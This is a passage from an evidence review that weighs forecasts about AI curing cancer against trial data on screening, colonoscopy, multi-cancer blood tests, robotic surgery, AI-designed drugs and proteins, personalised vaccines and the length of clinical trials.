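In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel thinks the extra cancers found in MASAI suggest a real benefit, because most were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. But overdiagnosis would also produce small tumours that have not spread. The grades of the earliest cancers are better evidence. AI helped find 23 more cancers that were still confined to the milk ducts or lobules. About half of these were high-grade, the kind most likely to become dangerous, and there was no increase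 in the lowest grade. Fewer cancers in the AI group at later screenings would show that AI had mostly found cancers earlier instead of finding harmless ones.

Early detection can save lives. In 2011 an American trial of about 53,000 heavy smokers and former smokers found that yearly CT scans reduced lung cancer deaths by 20% compared with chest X-rays. Radiologists read those scans without modern AI. AI that reads lung scans, like the model Oracle has built into its platform, might let more hospitals offer such screening.

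### Newer breast trials

AI can also help select women for an MRI scan. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes ScreenTrustMRI, a Swedish randomised trial published in *The Lancet* on 30 November 2026. An AI program identified 1,315 women whose mammograms looked normal but whose cancer risk seemed high, and the researchers offered some of them an MRI scan. Over 27 months, 26.1 per 1,000 women without MRI had an invasive tumour over 15 millimetres, a cancer that had reached the lymph nodes, or an interval cancer, compared with 4.8 per 1,000 with MRI.

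That is a large effect on an outcome that matters to patients, but it is based on few cancers. If the groups were equal in size, about 17 women had an interval cancer in the group without MRI and three in the group with it. The trial compared MRI with no MRI, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from using AI to select the women. An earlier trial, DENSE, selected women with very dense breast tissue. MRI prevented 4.1 interval cancers per 1,000 women in that trial, against 19.4 in the Swedish one. This suggests that selection by AI worked well, but the two trials took place in different countries and years.

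Tests on stored images are much weaker evidence. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's system on 115,973 old mammograms from England's National Health Service (NHS). The system caught 54.1% of the cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist, and wrongly flagged about 57 of every 1,000 healthy women, compared with 48. When the researchers ran it in the background at 12 clinics, they had to reset its threshold for flagging cancer because the new images differed from the old ones.

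MASAI tested one AI system in one country, and *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of work up to 2025, calls for a randomised trial in a second health system. Denmark's capital region also found about one more cancer per 1,000 women with AI, and called back 20.5% fewer women, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, but that study was not randomised. England has now started a much bigger trial, with nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). In *Real potential but not a quick fix*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that it will not fix the immediate shortage of radiologists. The trial will finish recruiting shortly before Ellison's first deadline, and any effect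 on deaths will take years longer to measure.

### Colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software analyzes the video and marks possible adenomas. Because finding more adenomas means more can be removed, colonoscopy is one of the few areas where Ellison's methods might reduce the number of new cancers instead of just finding them earlier.

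*Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* combines 48 randomised trials with 38,986 patients. The three AI systems with the strongest evidence raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma by 15% to 26%. In another analysis, cited in *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, AI raised this share from 36.7% to 44.7%, but the share with an advanced growth, the type most likely to become cancer, rose only from 11.5% to 12.7%.

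Douglas Corley and colleagues found in 2014 that for each extra percentage point in a doctor's detection rate, patients had a 3% lower risk of later bowel cancer. If the same held for the eight points that AI adds, the risk would fall by about a fifth. The real reduction is probably smaller, because careful doctors find more growths of every size, while AI mostly adds small ones. Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, studied 1,356 people in Taiwan whose doctors were already good at finding adenomas. AI helped significantly only among people who had tested positive for blood in their stool. The extra growths were tiny and led to more frequent check-ups.

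Doctors may also get worse at working without AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that Polish doctors did without AI, before and after their clinics introduced it. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 points with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and a co-author told GI & Hepatology News that they had expected a smaller effect.

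The Decoder points out that the study was observational and covered one AI system. Because it was observational, a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. A clinic that always uses AI might accept some loss of skill if doctors and AI together still find more than doctors alone did. But doctors are supposed to catch what the AI misses, and they may do that less well if they look less carefully.

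### Blood tests for many cancers

Screening finds only 14.1% of cancers in the United States and 6.2% in the United Kingdom, according to *Evaluating the Safety Performance and Clinical Utility* (2026). If AI increased the number of cancers found by every American screening programme by 29%, as in the MASAI trial, the share would still be about 18%. Most deadly cancers, including those of the pancreas and ovary, have no recommended screening test for the general public. A single blood test for all of them would be a much bigger change, and Ellison has been promising one since 2025.

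Of these tests, Galleri, made by the American company GRAIL, has the most evidence. Dying cells release short fragments of DNA into the blood. The DNA carries chemical tags called methyl groups, which help switch genes on and off, and tumours have them in unusual places. The laboratory reads these tags, and a program called a classifier checks them for combinations typical of cancer. The classifier was trained on blood samples from people whose diagnosis was known.

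A pattern of tags might occur in one in 1,000 fragments from tumours but only one in 100,000 from healthy tissue. A single fragment with that pattern is weak evidence of cancer, because blood contains so much healthy DNA. If the sample has many fragments with several such patterns, a tumour becomes the most likely explanation. The classifier adds up this evidence and reports a cancer signal if the total passes a threshold. It then uses differences in the patterns between organs to predict where the cancer is.

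The test is meant to find cancer early, but small tumours release very little DNA. Eric Klein and colleagues found in 2021 that the test detected 90% of stage 4 cancers, which have spread to distant organs, but only 17% of stage 1 cancers, which are small and local.

#### The NHS-Galleri trial

The first randomised trial of such a test recruited about 142,000 people aged 50 to 77 with no symptoms of cancer, in eight regions of England. Nurses took blood from everyone at the start and again one and two years later, but the laboratory tested the samples of only half. All participants could also go to the usual NHS screening. The researchers hoped to reduce diagnoses at stage 3 or 4 by 20% across 12 types of cancer.

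LabMedica's *GRAIL Presents Full Results from NHS-Galleri Trial at ASCO 2026* (2026) reports that late-stage diagnoses were 3% more common in the tested group, with a margin of error from 8% fewer to 14% more. That range includes no effect but excludes the 20% reduction.

The results for stage 4 alone look better, though the reported figures vary. In May 2026, University of Exeter's *Screening with a multi-cancer blood test reduced the most advanced cancers* quoted an investigator who described a reduction of more than 20%. Clinical Lab Products reports 22% for the second round of testing and 26% for the third. Over the whole trial the reduction was 14%, which Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Grail multicancer early detection test*, a doctor's summary of the full paper, notes was not statistically significant. There is good reason to look at later rounds separately, because the first round finds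 advanced cancers that were there before the trial began, but leaving out the least favourable year also makes the test look more effective.

The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint* reports 3,637 cancers in the tested group and 3,400 in the other. Screening found 1,173 of the cancers in the tested group and 290 in the other, and 20% fewer people in the tested group learned of their cancer in an emergency. As with the extra cancers in MASAI, nobody yet knows how many of the 237 extra cancers here would have become dangerous. Ellison said in 2025 that AI could distinguish harmless cases from dangerous ones, but this trial did not show that it can.

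The blood test in a major NHS trial raises few false alarms but misses most cancers. *First papers published in major NHS cancer blood test trial* (Vennells, 2026) reports that about 1% of people tested positive, that about half of them had cancer, and that the test detected around a third of all cancers. At those rates, if 10,000 people took the test, about 100 would test positive and 50 of those would have cancer. The test would miss cancer in roughly 100 others, who might be falsely reassured. An editorial published with the main results gave "an unambiguous 'no'" to the question of whether the test was ready for population-wide screening.

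#### From late-stage cancers to deaths

The trial was too small to show whether the test saves lives. A modelling study, *Clinical Significance of a Multicancer Screening Trial With Stage-Based End Points*, had estimated that testing people once a year for three years would reduce late-stage cancers by 6% to 23% and cancer deaths over five years by 6% to 9%. So even if the trial had succeeded, the test's effect on deaths would have been modest.

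A simple calculation gives a similar answer. In an American model cited in *Evaluating the Safety Performance and Clinical Utility*, stage 4 cancers made up 18% of diagnoses but caused 48% of cancer deaths within five years. If the test prevented 14% of stage 4 diagnoses for every type of cancer, and all those patients survived, deaths would fall by 7% (0.14 × 48%). If it prevented 26%, the third round's figure, deaths would fall by 12%, while Ellison's forecast requires a fall of at least 50%.

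Not all of those patients would survive, and perhaps few would. Usha Menon and colleagues reported in 2021 on a trial of ovarian cancer screening in more than 200,000 British women. A yearly blood test, with scans for women with worrying results, led to 24.5% fewer stage 4 diagnoses but did not reduce deaths from the disease. Some tumours may be deadly even when doctors find them sooner. According to a pooled analysis described in The Cancer Letter's *Pooled analysis questions reliability of an endpoint used in multi-cancer detection trials*, it is hard to use late-stage diagnoses to predict deaths when one test covers many cancers. GRAIL defends its use of late-stage diagnoses as a measure.

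Mass testing also takes up doctors' time. A study summarised by Epocrates linked the trial to modest delays in diagnosis for other patients in the regions that took part, possibly because people who tested positive needed scans too. The British government still announced another trial of blood tests in November 2026. It will involve tens of thousands of patients (Department of Health and Social Care's *New NHS blood test trial to help spot cancers earlier* (2026)) and at least 200 GP practices (Healthcare Today's *Blood test trial will help the NHS spot cancers earlier* (2026)).

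### Robotic surgery

Surgeons control nearly all the robots in operating theatres today. With da Vinci, the most widely used system, the surgeon sits at a console, watches a magnified picture and moves two handles. The robot's arms copy the movements inside the patient without the surgeon's hand tremor. The surgeon decides where to cut, whereas an autonomous robot would have to recognise the tissue, choose each movement and detect its own mistakes.

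In cancer operations, surgeon-controlled robots have mostly done about as well as conventional surgery. Dipen Parekh and colleagues (2018) compared robotic and open surgery in 350 Americans with bladder cancer. Two years later, 72.3% of the robotic group and 71.6% of the open group were alive with no progression of their cancer. David Jayne and colleagues (2017) studied 471 people with rectal cancer. Surgeons had to switch to open surgery in 8.1% of robotic operations and 12.2% of ordinary keyhole operations, a difference that may be due to chance.

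The best result for robotic surgery comes from a Chinese trial of 1,240 people with rectal cancer. Qingyang Feng and colleagues reported in 2025 that the cancer came back in or near the same place within three years in 1.6% of patients after robotic surgery and 4.0% after ordinary keyhole surgery. Overall survival did not differ significantly. This supports Ellison's view that a more precise operation leaves less cancer behind, but there is little room for improvement when only 4% of patients have such a recurrence after ordinary keyhole surgery.

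A technically impressive operation can also have worse results. Pedro Ramirez and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 631 women with early cervical cancer to open surgery or keyhole surgery, which leaves smaller wounds. After four and a half years, 96.5% of the open group and 86.0% of the keyhole group were free of the disease. Surgeons used a robot in only about a sixth of the keyhole operations, so the trial is weak evidence about robotic surgery. Many hospitals had adopted the keyhole method before anyone had tested it in a randomized trial.

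#### A robot that works alone

In July 2025 Ji Woong Kim, Axel Krieger and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University published the most advanced experiment so far with an autonomous surgical robot. They trained it on recordings of people operating on pig gallbladders. One AI model processes the camera images and outputs the next step in words, such as an instruction to grip the duct. A second model converts those words into arm movements. If a clip is about to go in the wrong place, the first model can output an instruction to move left and try again.

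The robot carried out 17 steps of a gallbladder removal, clipping and cutting the duct and the artery, on eight gallbladders it had not seen before. It succeeded every time without help, though more slowly than a surgeon. Eight successes out of eight are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 31%, which would be far too high for patients. The gallbladders also came from dead animals, so they did not bleed or move with each breath, and the robot was not looking for a tumour. No robot could do this ten years ago, and AI is improving so fast that a robot may well do such steps in patients by 2036, although cutting out a tumour with a blurred edge is harder.

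#### Finding the edge of a tumour

Ellison claims that robots can see individual cells and "cut between a layer of healthy cells and a layer of cancer cells", as quoted by Constellation Research. A cancer cell is about 10 to 20 micrometres wide. Today's surgical robots are typically accurate to a millimetre, so they could miss the boundary by 50 to 100 cells. Soft tissue also shifts when a surgeon cuts it, so a map of the tumour soon goes out of date.

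Before some brain operations, patients drink 5-ALA, which helps surgeons see the tumour by making it glow pink under blue light. In a 2006 randomised trial by Walter Stummer and colleagues, surgeons using 5-ALA removed all the visible tumour in 65% of patients, compared with 36% under ordinary light. Six months later, 41% of the 5-ALA group were alive without progression, compared with 21% of the others. But the 5-ALA group did not live significantly longer overall, because cells from these tumours spread through the brain well beyond the part that glows.

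Barbara Smith and colleagues (2023) tested a dye and a handheld camera that surgeons used to look for leftover cancer after removing a breast tumour. The camera helped them find it in 27 of 357 women (7.6%) but missed about half of the places where cancer remained. FastGlioma, an AI system from 2024, comes closest to what Ellison describes. Within about ten seconds, it estimates how much tumour is in fresh brain tissue viewed under a special microscope, but the surgeon still has to cut out each sample first.

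Mohs surgery, Ellison's example from 2025, works well because most of the skin cancers it treats grow in one connected piece. If the entire edge of the removed tissue is clean, the cancer is nearly always gone. The cure rate for the most common kind is already about 99%, so a robot could make the operation quicker and cheaper but hardly more successful. Many other tumours send out strands or single cells, so surgeons also remove a border of normal-looking tissue. A robot that removed only the cells it identified as cancer would leave behind any it missed.

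Autonomous robots might do more good where there are too few surgeons. A robot no better than an average surgeon could save a woman in rural Africa who would otherwise get no operation. She would still need an anaesthetic, a sterile operating theatre and somebody to find the cancer in time.

#### Cancer that has spread

Surgery cures cancer only if the surgeon removes every cell that could regrow, or other treatments kill those left behind. Leukaemias have no tumour to remove, because the cancer is in the blood and bone marrow. Once a solid tumour has spread, the liver, lungs and bones may contain clusters of its cells too small to show on any scan. Surgery can sometimes cure a patient whose bowel cancer has formed a few visible tumours in the liver, but most such patients relapse because cancer cells had already spread elsewhere.

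The same thing happens to many patients with early cancer. A surgeon may remove a breast tumour with a clean edge, and the cancer may return in the bones six years later because a few cells had left the breast before the operation. Doctors often give drugs after successful surgery because drugs travel through the blood and can reach unseen cells that a surgical robot cannot.

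## AI-designed cancer drugs, personalised vaccines and the length of trials

Ellison's cancer forecast therefore depends mainly on drugs and vaccines. AI already shortens the first part of a drug's development, when researchers look for a molecule worth testing. But human trials take up most of the development time, and AI has done much less to shorten them.

### From target to approval

Researchers start by choosing a target, a molecule in the body, usually a protein, that the drug should act on. A good cancer target is one that the tumour needs and healthy tissue can do without. AI can search genetic data from thousands of tumours for proteins that are often damaged or overactive. Choosing a better target could improve a drug's chances in trials years later. Eric Minikel and colleagues estimated in 2024 that drugs whose targets have support from human genetics are 2.6 times as likely to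 get from the first human trial to approval.

Chemists then need a molecule that binds to the target. Traditionally they make and test thousands, changing a few atoms at a time. An AI model can propose structures and predict which ones will bind, dissolve in the blood or damage the liver, so chemists have fewer to make. The best-known example is rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for lung scarring. According to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, Insilico went from choosing the target to a finished molecule in about 18 months, compared with the typical four to five years.

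After tests on cells and animals, the drug enters human trials. The table uses figures from BIO, an American industry association, for drug programmes between 2011 and 2020. The lengths are averages for all diseases, but the pass rates are for cancer drugs only.

| Stage | Main question | Average length | Cancer drugs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 2.3 years | 49% |
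| Phase 2 | Does it seem to work? | 3.6 years | 25% |
| Phase 3 | Is it better than the standard treatment? | 3.3 years | 48% |
| Regulator's review | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | 1.3 years | 92% |

The stages add up to 10.5 years, and multiplying the pass rates gives a 5.3% chance that a cancer drug entering phase 1 will be approved. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites a similar estimate of 10.8 years for the three phases and a less than 5% chance of passing them all. For all diseases, *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* gives a median of 8.3 years in clinical development and a success rate of 7.9%.

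If a drug takes four and a half years to find and ten and a half to test and approve, cutting the search to 18 months reduces the total by a fifth, from 15 years to 12.

Some of the remaining time is also avoidable. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says a phase 1 trial lasts several months and a phase 2 trial up to two years, as AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* notes. The averages in the table are longer partly because companies run several trials in one phase and stop between phases to analyse data, raise money and negotiate with hospitals. AI could speed up the paperwork and the analysis, but doctors would often still have to wait to see whether a patient's cancer comes back.

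### AI-designed drugs in trials

In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues published the first widely cited count of how AI-discovered drugs perform in human trials. They found 75 that had entered trials since 2015, about half of them for cancer. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that, of these drugs, 24 had finished phase 1 by the end of 2023 and 21 of them had succeeded, while 10 had finished phase 2 and 4 had succeeded. The phase 1 success rate of 87.5% is well above the usual 40% to 65%. The phase 2 rate of 40% is typical, though with only ten drugs the true rate could be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

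*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a plausible explanation. Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, and AI is good at designing molecules that the body absorbs and tolerates. Phase 2 tests the idea that blocking the drug's target will help patients, and AI has not yet made such ideas more reliable. The phase 1 result may also overstate AI's contribution. Bender and colleagues, cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, point out that most of these programmes chose well-studied targets, where unexpected problems are less likely however the molecule is designed.

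A higher phase 1 success rate would still help. If 87.5% of cancer drugs passed phase 1 and success rates in later phases stayed the same, the chance of approval would rise from 5.3% to 9.4%. Companies would get nearly twice as many cancer drugs approved from the same number of candidates, though about nine in ten would still fail.

The record since then is mixed. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*, a later review, finds that AI-designed compounds advance through trials at about the same rate as others. It mentions DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder that its developers dropped after phase 1 although it seemed safe. Exscientia stopped work on a cancer drug meant to help the immune system attack tumours after a competitor's data suggested that such drugs do little, according to *AI in Drug Discovery*. *Redefining drug discovery* describes a better result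 for rentosertib, which was tested in a disease other than cancer. In a small phase 2a trial, with 71 patients at 21 Chinese sites, patients tolerated the drug well and those on the higher dose breathed better.

One of the most advanced candidates is Relay Therapeutics' zovegalisib, which entered phase 3 in 2025 for breast cancers with a mutation in the gene PIK3CA. Relay combined long computer simulations of how the target protein moves with machine learning and ordinary laboratory work, so whether the drug counts as AI-designed depends on how the term is defined. Recursion used AI to find a new use for an existing compound, REC-4881, and is testing it in people with an inherited condition that fills the bowel with growths and nearly always leads to cancer. In a small group of patients, the growths shrank by a median of 43% in about three months, but there was no comparison group.

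No AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval as of 18 November 2026, according to the tracker AIAIAI.FYI. The closest was zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug on which the FDA should decide in early 2027, though according to the tracker, people also dispute whether it counts as AI-discovered.

Diario del Pueblo's *China aprueba la comercialización del primer fármaco innovador asistido por IA* (2026) reported in September that China had approved a drug developed with the help of AI. The drug is a tablet for mild and moderate COVID-19 from Westlake University in Hangzhou, and its approval is conditional. Liu (2026), in *我国首款AI辅助创新药获批上市*, reports that the work took three and a half years from discovery to the end of the clinical trials. The team screened a library of 49 billion compounds and were left with more than 100 promising ones, each of which they would normally have had to make and test. An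 AI model picked nine, and six of them strongly blocked an enzyme the virus needs to copy itself.

This success shows how quickly a drug can reach patients when the conditions are right. Other companies had already shown that blocking this enzyme works against the virus, and patients with COVID-19 get better or worse within days. In contrast, a trial of a drug meant to stop breast cancer from returning may need five years to show whether the drug works.

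### Proteins designed on a computer

Many cancer drugs are proteins, mostly antibodies, that attach to a target and block it. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code.

凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) reports two experiments. In the first, GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes of small proteins to fit five targets. Specialised models then worked out which amino acids would fold into those shapes and helped choose which designs to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound to their target in the laboratory, including at least one for each target. In the second, the models rewrote the parts of six small antibodies that bind to the target, and 128 of 182 new versions (70%) still bound. This task was easier because the original antibodies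 already bound their targets.

RFdiffusion, a specialised program, had a success rate of 19% in its original paper. Other recent projects have also done better than GPT-6.2:

| Designer | Share of tested designs that bound |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2, with specialised models for sequences and selection | 10.9% |
| Claude, running specialised open-source tools | 22.6% to 35.1% |
| Biohub's protein models, small proteins | 36% to 88% |
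| Biohub's protein models, antibody formats | 15% to 29% |

The Claude figures come from Anthropic and the Biohub figures from Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026). Biohub is a non-profit research organisation. The projects used different targets, and some proteins are much easier to bind than others, so the table is not a fair ranking. OpenAI's result is new because it shows that a general-purpose model can do this work.

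Biohub says its computer search for proteins that bind five cancer and immune targets took days instead of several months. This work still costs money, though very little for a drug company. Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, notes that Claude's longest run used 12,500 hours of computing on advanced chips, and says the laboratory tests probably cost more than $100,000 on top of that.

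A laboratory binding test measures whether the protein sticks to its target, and usually how tightly. Chemists express tightness as the dissociation constant, *K*, the concentration at which the protein occupies half of the target molecules. At any concentration *C*:

share of target occupied = *C* ÷ (*C* + *K*)

For one target, Anthropic reports that Claude's best design had a dissociation constant (*K*) of 3.9 nanomolar, compared with 45 nanomolar for the winner of an open competition. At a concentration of 10 nanomolar, Claude's design would occupy 72% of the target and the competition winner 18%. If the two proteins were otherwise equal, a patient could therefore take a much smaller dose of Claude's.

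But a protein can stick to a target without blocking it. For one target, PD-L1, Biohub also showed that its proteins restored signalling in immune cells in the laboratory. Tumours use PD-L1 to switch off the immune cells that attack them. Approved drugs already block the same pathway, so even a perfect new PD-L1 blocker might cure few additional people.

A binding test also doesn't show whether the protein will get deep into a tumour, whether the patient's immune system will destroy it, or whether it will harm healthy organs. The tumour may also become resistant to it. Sotorasib, approved in 2021, was the first drug to block KRAS, a protein that researchers had been trying to block for decades. In a phase 3 lung cancer trial published in 2023, Adrianus de Langen and colleagues found that sotorasib held the disease back for a median of 5.6 months, against 4.5 months with chemotherapy, and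 that patients lived no longer. Using AI to design the same drug faster would not have changed these results.

### Personalised vaccines

A personalised cancer vaccine treats someone who already has cancer. Surgeons remove the tumour, and a laboratory sequences its DNA along with DNA from the patient's healthy cells. Comparing the two reveals the tumour's mutations, some of which change the proteins it makes. Software then predicts which altered protein fragments, called neoantigens, the patient's cells will display on their surface and the immune system will recognise as foreign. These predictions matter because a tumour can have hundreds of mutations and the vaccine has room for only a few dozen.

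The manufacturer makes a strand of messenger RNA (mRNA) with instructions for the chosen fragments, and a nurse injects it. The patient's cells use the instructions to make the fragments. This trains T cells, the immune cells that kill diseased cells, to attack anything that carries those fragments. The mRNA soon breaks down and does not become part of the patient's DNA, according to a background document from Merck (2026).

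Intismeran, a personalised vaccine from Moderna and Merck, carries up to 34 neoantigens. In its phase 2b trial, 157 melanoma patients received Keytruda after surgery, either alone or with the vaccine. Keytruda stops tumours from switching off T cells. After a median of five years, the risk of recurrence or death was 49% lower with the vaccine, with a margin of error from 11% to 71%, according to Merck (2026). Only 14 patients had died, too few to tell whether the vaccine helped people live longer.

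The phase 3 results came out on 22 October 2026, five days before Ellison's keynote. *Merck, Moderna Cancer Vaccine Cuts Melanoma Recurrence Risk by 42%* (Steinzor, 2026) reports on 1,137 patients followed for a median of 24.6 months. The margin of error for the 42% reduction is 25% to 55%. After two years, 82.2% of the vaccine group were alive without a recurrence, compared with 70.0% of those on Keytruda alone, so the vaccine prevented a recurrence or death in about 12 of every 100 patients over that period. Severe side effects were about equally common in both groups.

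This is the best evidence so far for anything like the AI-designed vaccines Ellison described in 2025, and it is good news for patients, though still some way from a cure. Survival data are not yet mature, and regulators had not approved the vaccine by early December. It may take several years to learn whether the vaccine works better than existing immunotherapies, according to MarketWatch's *Moderna's cancer vaccine is 'likely' to get approved* (2026). Analysts at RBC, quoted by Steinzor, think giving immunotherapy before surgery might work about as well for less money.

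The trial also suggests that faster production would change little. Cutting it from about six weeks to the 48 hours Ellison imagined could help a patient whose cancer is about to return. But patients get up to nine doses three weeks apart, and in the first six months those on the vaccine relapsed as often as those not on it. The difference appeared only later. Moderna first gave the vaccine to patients in 2017 and started phase 3 in 2023, and it took nine years in all to show that the vaccine works.

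Melanoma is probably one of the easier cancers for this approach, because sunlight causes many mutations, which give the software plenty of neoantigens to choose from. But melanoma causes only 1.4% of American cancer deaths. Moderna and Merck's ongoing trials in lung, bladder and kidney cancer, including three phase 3 trials in lung cancer, matter far more to Ellison's forecast.

Pancreatic cancer, which has few mutations and very low survival rates, is a harder test. Vinod Balachandran and colleagues in New York gave 16 patients autogene cevumeran, a similar vaccine from BioNTech and Genentech, after surgery, together with immunotherapy and chemotherapy. In 2025 they reported results after a median follow-up of 3.2 years. Two of the eight patients with a strong T-cell response to the vaccine had relapsed, compared with seven of the eight without one.

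That is a striking difference in a disease that usually comes back. But the trial had no control group, and patients whose immune systems respond well to a vaccine might have done better without it. All 16 patients also had tumours that surgeons could remove, unlike most people with pancreatic cancer. A randomised phase 2 trial with about 260 patients is now testing whether the vaccine caused the difference.

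### Finding patients for trials

Ellison is right that too few patients can join trials. Joseph Unger and colleagues estimated in 2024 that 7.1% of American cancer patients take part in a treatment trial. A 2019 review by Unger and others found that 56% of patients had no suitable trial at their hospital, 22% did not meet the entry rules, 15% were eligible but didn't join, and 8% enrolled. The biggest obstacle was therefore the one Ellison described, that only some hospitals run the trials.

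Ellison is also right that trial participants are not diverse enough. Jonathan Loree and colleagues found in 2019 that only 3% of participants in the trials that led to FDA cancer drug approvals over a decade were Black.

AI can help find eligible patients. A trial may have 30 entry rules, and a nurse has to check them against hundreds of pages of notes. In a randomised trial at a Boston hospital group in 2025, Ozan Unlu and colleagues compared staff who searched records by hand with staff who used a language model. Each group worked through about 2,200 patients for a heart failure trial. The staff with AI enrolled 35 people and the others 19. Heart failure records are probably simpler than cancer records, which include gene tests and a long list of past drugs, but today's models should be able to handle those too. Oracle's agreement with AstraZeneca is about this kind of search.

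But the software can't create a trial where none exists. A small hospital also needs staff to give the drug, take the scans and report side effects, and a drug company willing to pay for them.

Faster recruitment shortens a trial by less than the recruitment time it saves. Suppose a trial takes 24 months to recruit 600 patients and follows them for 24 months more. The average patient joins at month 12, so average follow-up is 36 months. If AI halves recruitment to 12 months, the average patient joins at month 6, but doctors still need about 36 months of follow-up to see as many deaths. The trial then takes 42 months instead of 48, a saving of one-eighth.

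The gain is bigger for trials that would otherwise end early, because completing them would give doctors answers they would never have had. Kristian Stensland and colleagues found in 2014 that 20% of later-stage adult cancer trials ended early, and that poor recruitment was the reason for 39% of those. Poor recruitment therefore ended about one trial in 13.

### Measuring success sooner

Researchers can also shorten trials by measuring an outcome that comes before death, such as whether a tumour shrinks or how long it takes to grow again. The melanoma trial counted recurrences. Emerson Chen and colleagues estimated in 2019 that cancer trials finish about 11 months sooner if researchers measure the time until the disease gets worse instead of survival, and about 19 months sooner if they measure tumour shrinkage.

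Researchers keep looking for earlier signs that a treatment works. In April 2024 the FDA's cancer advisers voted 12 to 0 in favour of letting trials in myeloma, a blood cancer, use very sensitive tests for leftover cancer cells in the bone marrow. These tests can give a result years before survival data can.

The risk is that a drug improves an early measure without helping patients. Under accelerated approval, the FDA can approve a drug on such a measure and require a further trial to confirm the benefit. In 2024, Ian Liu and colleagues examined 46 cancer drug approvals of this kind that had been granted more than five years earlier. Only 20 had been shown to help patients live longer or better. Weaker standards would therefore bring more drugs to patients by 2031, but many of them would not produce the reduction in deaths that Ellison's forecast requires.

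Amodei's argument that far better drugs would need much shorter trials holds up well in the mathematics. A survival trial ends when enough people have died to tell the groups apart. For two equal groups and a 90% chance of detecting a real effect, statisticians use roughly:

deaths needed = 42 ÷ (ln *h*)²

Here *h* is the death rate with the new drug divided by the death rate without it. A trial needs about 510 deaths if the drug cuts the death rate by a quarter (*h* = 0.75), about 87 if it halves the rate, and 22 if it cuts it by three quarters. Suppose 1,000 patients start on the same day, and a fifth of those on the old treatment die each year. The trial would take nearly four years for the weakest drug and about two months for the strongest.

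No regulator would end a trial after two months, because the drug could stop working or cause side effects later. But a near-cure would be obvious early, and doctors would think it unethical to withhold it from the control group. Such drugs are rare. Tito Fojo and colleagues calculated in 2014 that 71 drugs approved for solid tumours since 2002 had extended life by a median of 2.1 months.

#### New rules and simulated control groups

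Two changes at the FDA in 2026 could shorten development a little. In January it published draft guidance on Bayesian statistics, which let researchers combine a new trial's results with those of earlier studies, so they may need fewer new patients. In February its leaders announced that approval would normally require one convincing trial plus supporting evidence, instead of two trials. This second change will matter less for cancer than for other diseases, because the FDA has long approved many cancer drugs on a single trial.

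A more radical idea is to simulate the control group. A model trained on past patients' records predicts how each participant would have fared on the standard treatment, and researchers compare the prediction with what happened. A more cautious version keeps a real control group but makes the trial smaller. If the correlation between predictions and outcomes is *r*, the trial needs about (1 − *r*²) times the usual number of patients, so a correlation of 0.5 would reduce a 600-person trial to 450. The European Medicines Agency accepted a method of this kind in 2022, but only for outcomes measured on a continuous scale, which excludes survival.

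Dropping the real control group altogether is dangerous. In the 1990s, doctors gave tens of thousands of women with breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a transplant of bone marrow or blood stem cells. The women seemed to live much longer than past patients, but randomised trials later found little or no benefit. Doctors had chosen fitter women for the treatment, and those women would have outlived the average patient anyway. A model trained on old records could produce the same error if the records don't capture how fit patients were. Old records also contain no data on a new drug's effects, so a model can replace some of the controls but not the patients who take the drug.

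### A drug designed in January 2027

Both schedules below start with a hypothetical cancer drug, a promising one that an AI model produces in January 2027. The typical schedule allows two years for laboratory and animal tests, then uses BIO's averages for the later stages. The optimistic schedule assumes nine months for those tests, fast recruitment, no gaps between phases, an effect large enough to show up early, and a two-month review like those the FDA began offering for a few priority drugs in 2025.

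| Stage completed | Typical speed | Optimistic speed |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | January 2029 | October 2027 |
| Phase 1 | April 2031 | October 2028 |
| Phase 2 | late 2034 | April 2030 |
| Phase 3 | early 2038 | October 2032 |
| Approval | mid-2039 | December 2032 |

At typical speed, the drug would be in phase 2 at Ellison's first deadline, October 2031, and in phase 3 at the second, October 2036. At optimistic speed, it would reach patients more than a year after the first deadline and nearly four years before the second.

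A very effective drug could be approved even faster. Doctors gave imatinib to the first patient in June 1998, and the FDA approved it in May 2001 without waiting for phase 3, because nearly all patients' blood counts had returned to normal. If the imaginary drug entered trials in October 2027 and moved as fast as imatinib, patients could have it by September 2030. So an AI-designed drug could arrive before October 2031, but it would be only one drug, probably for one type of cancer.

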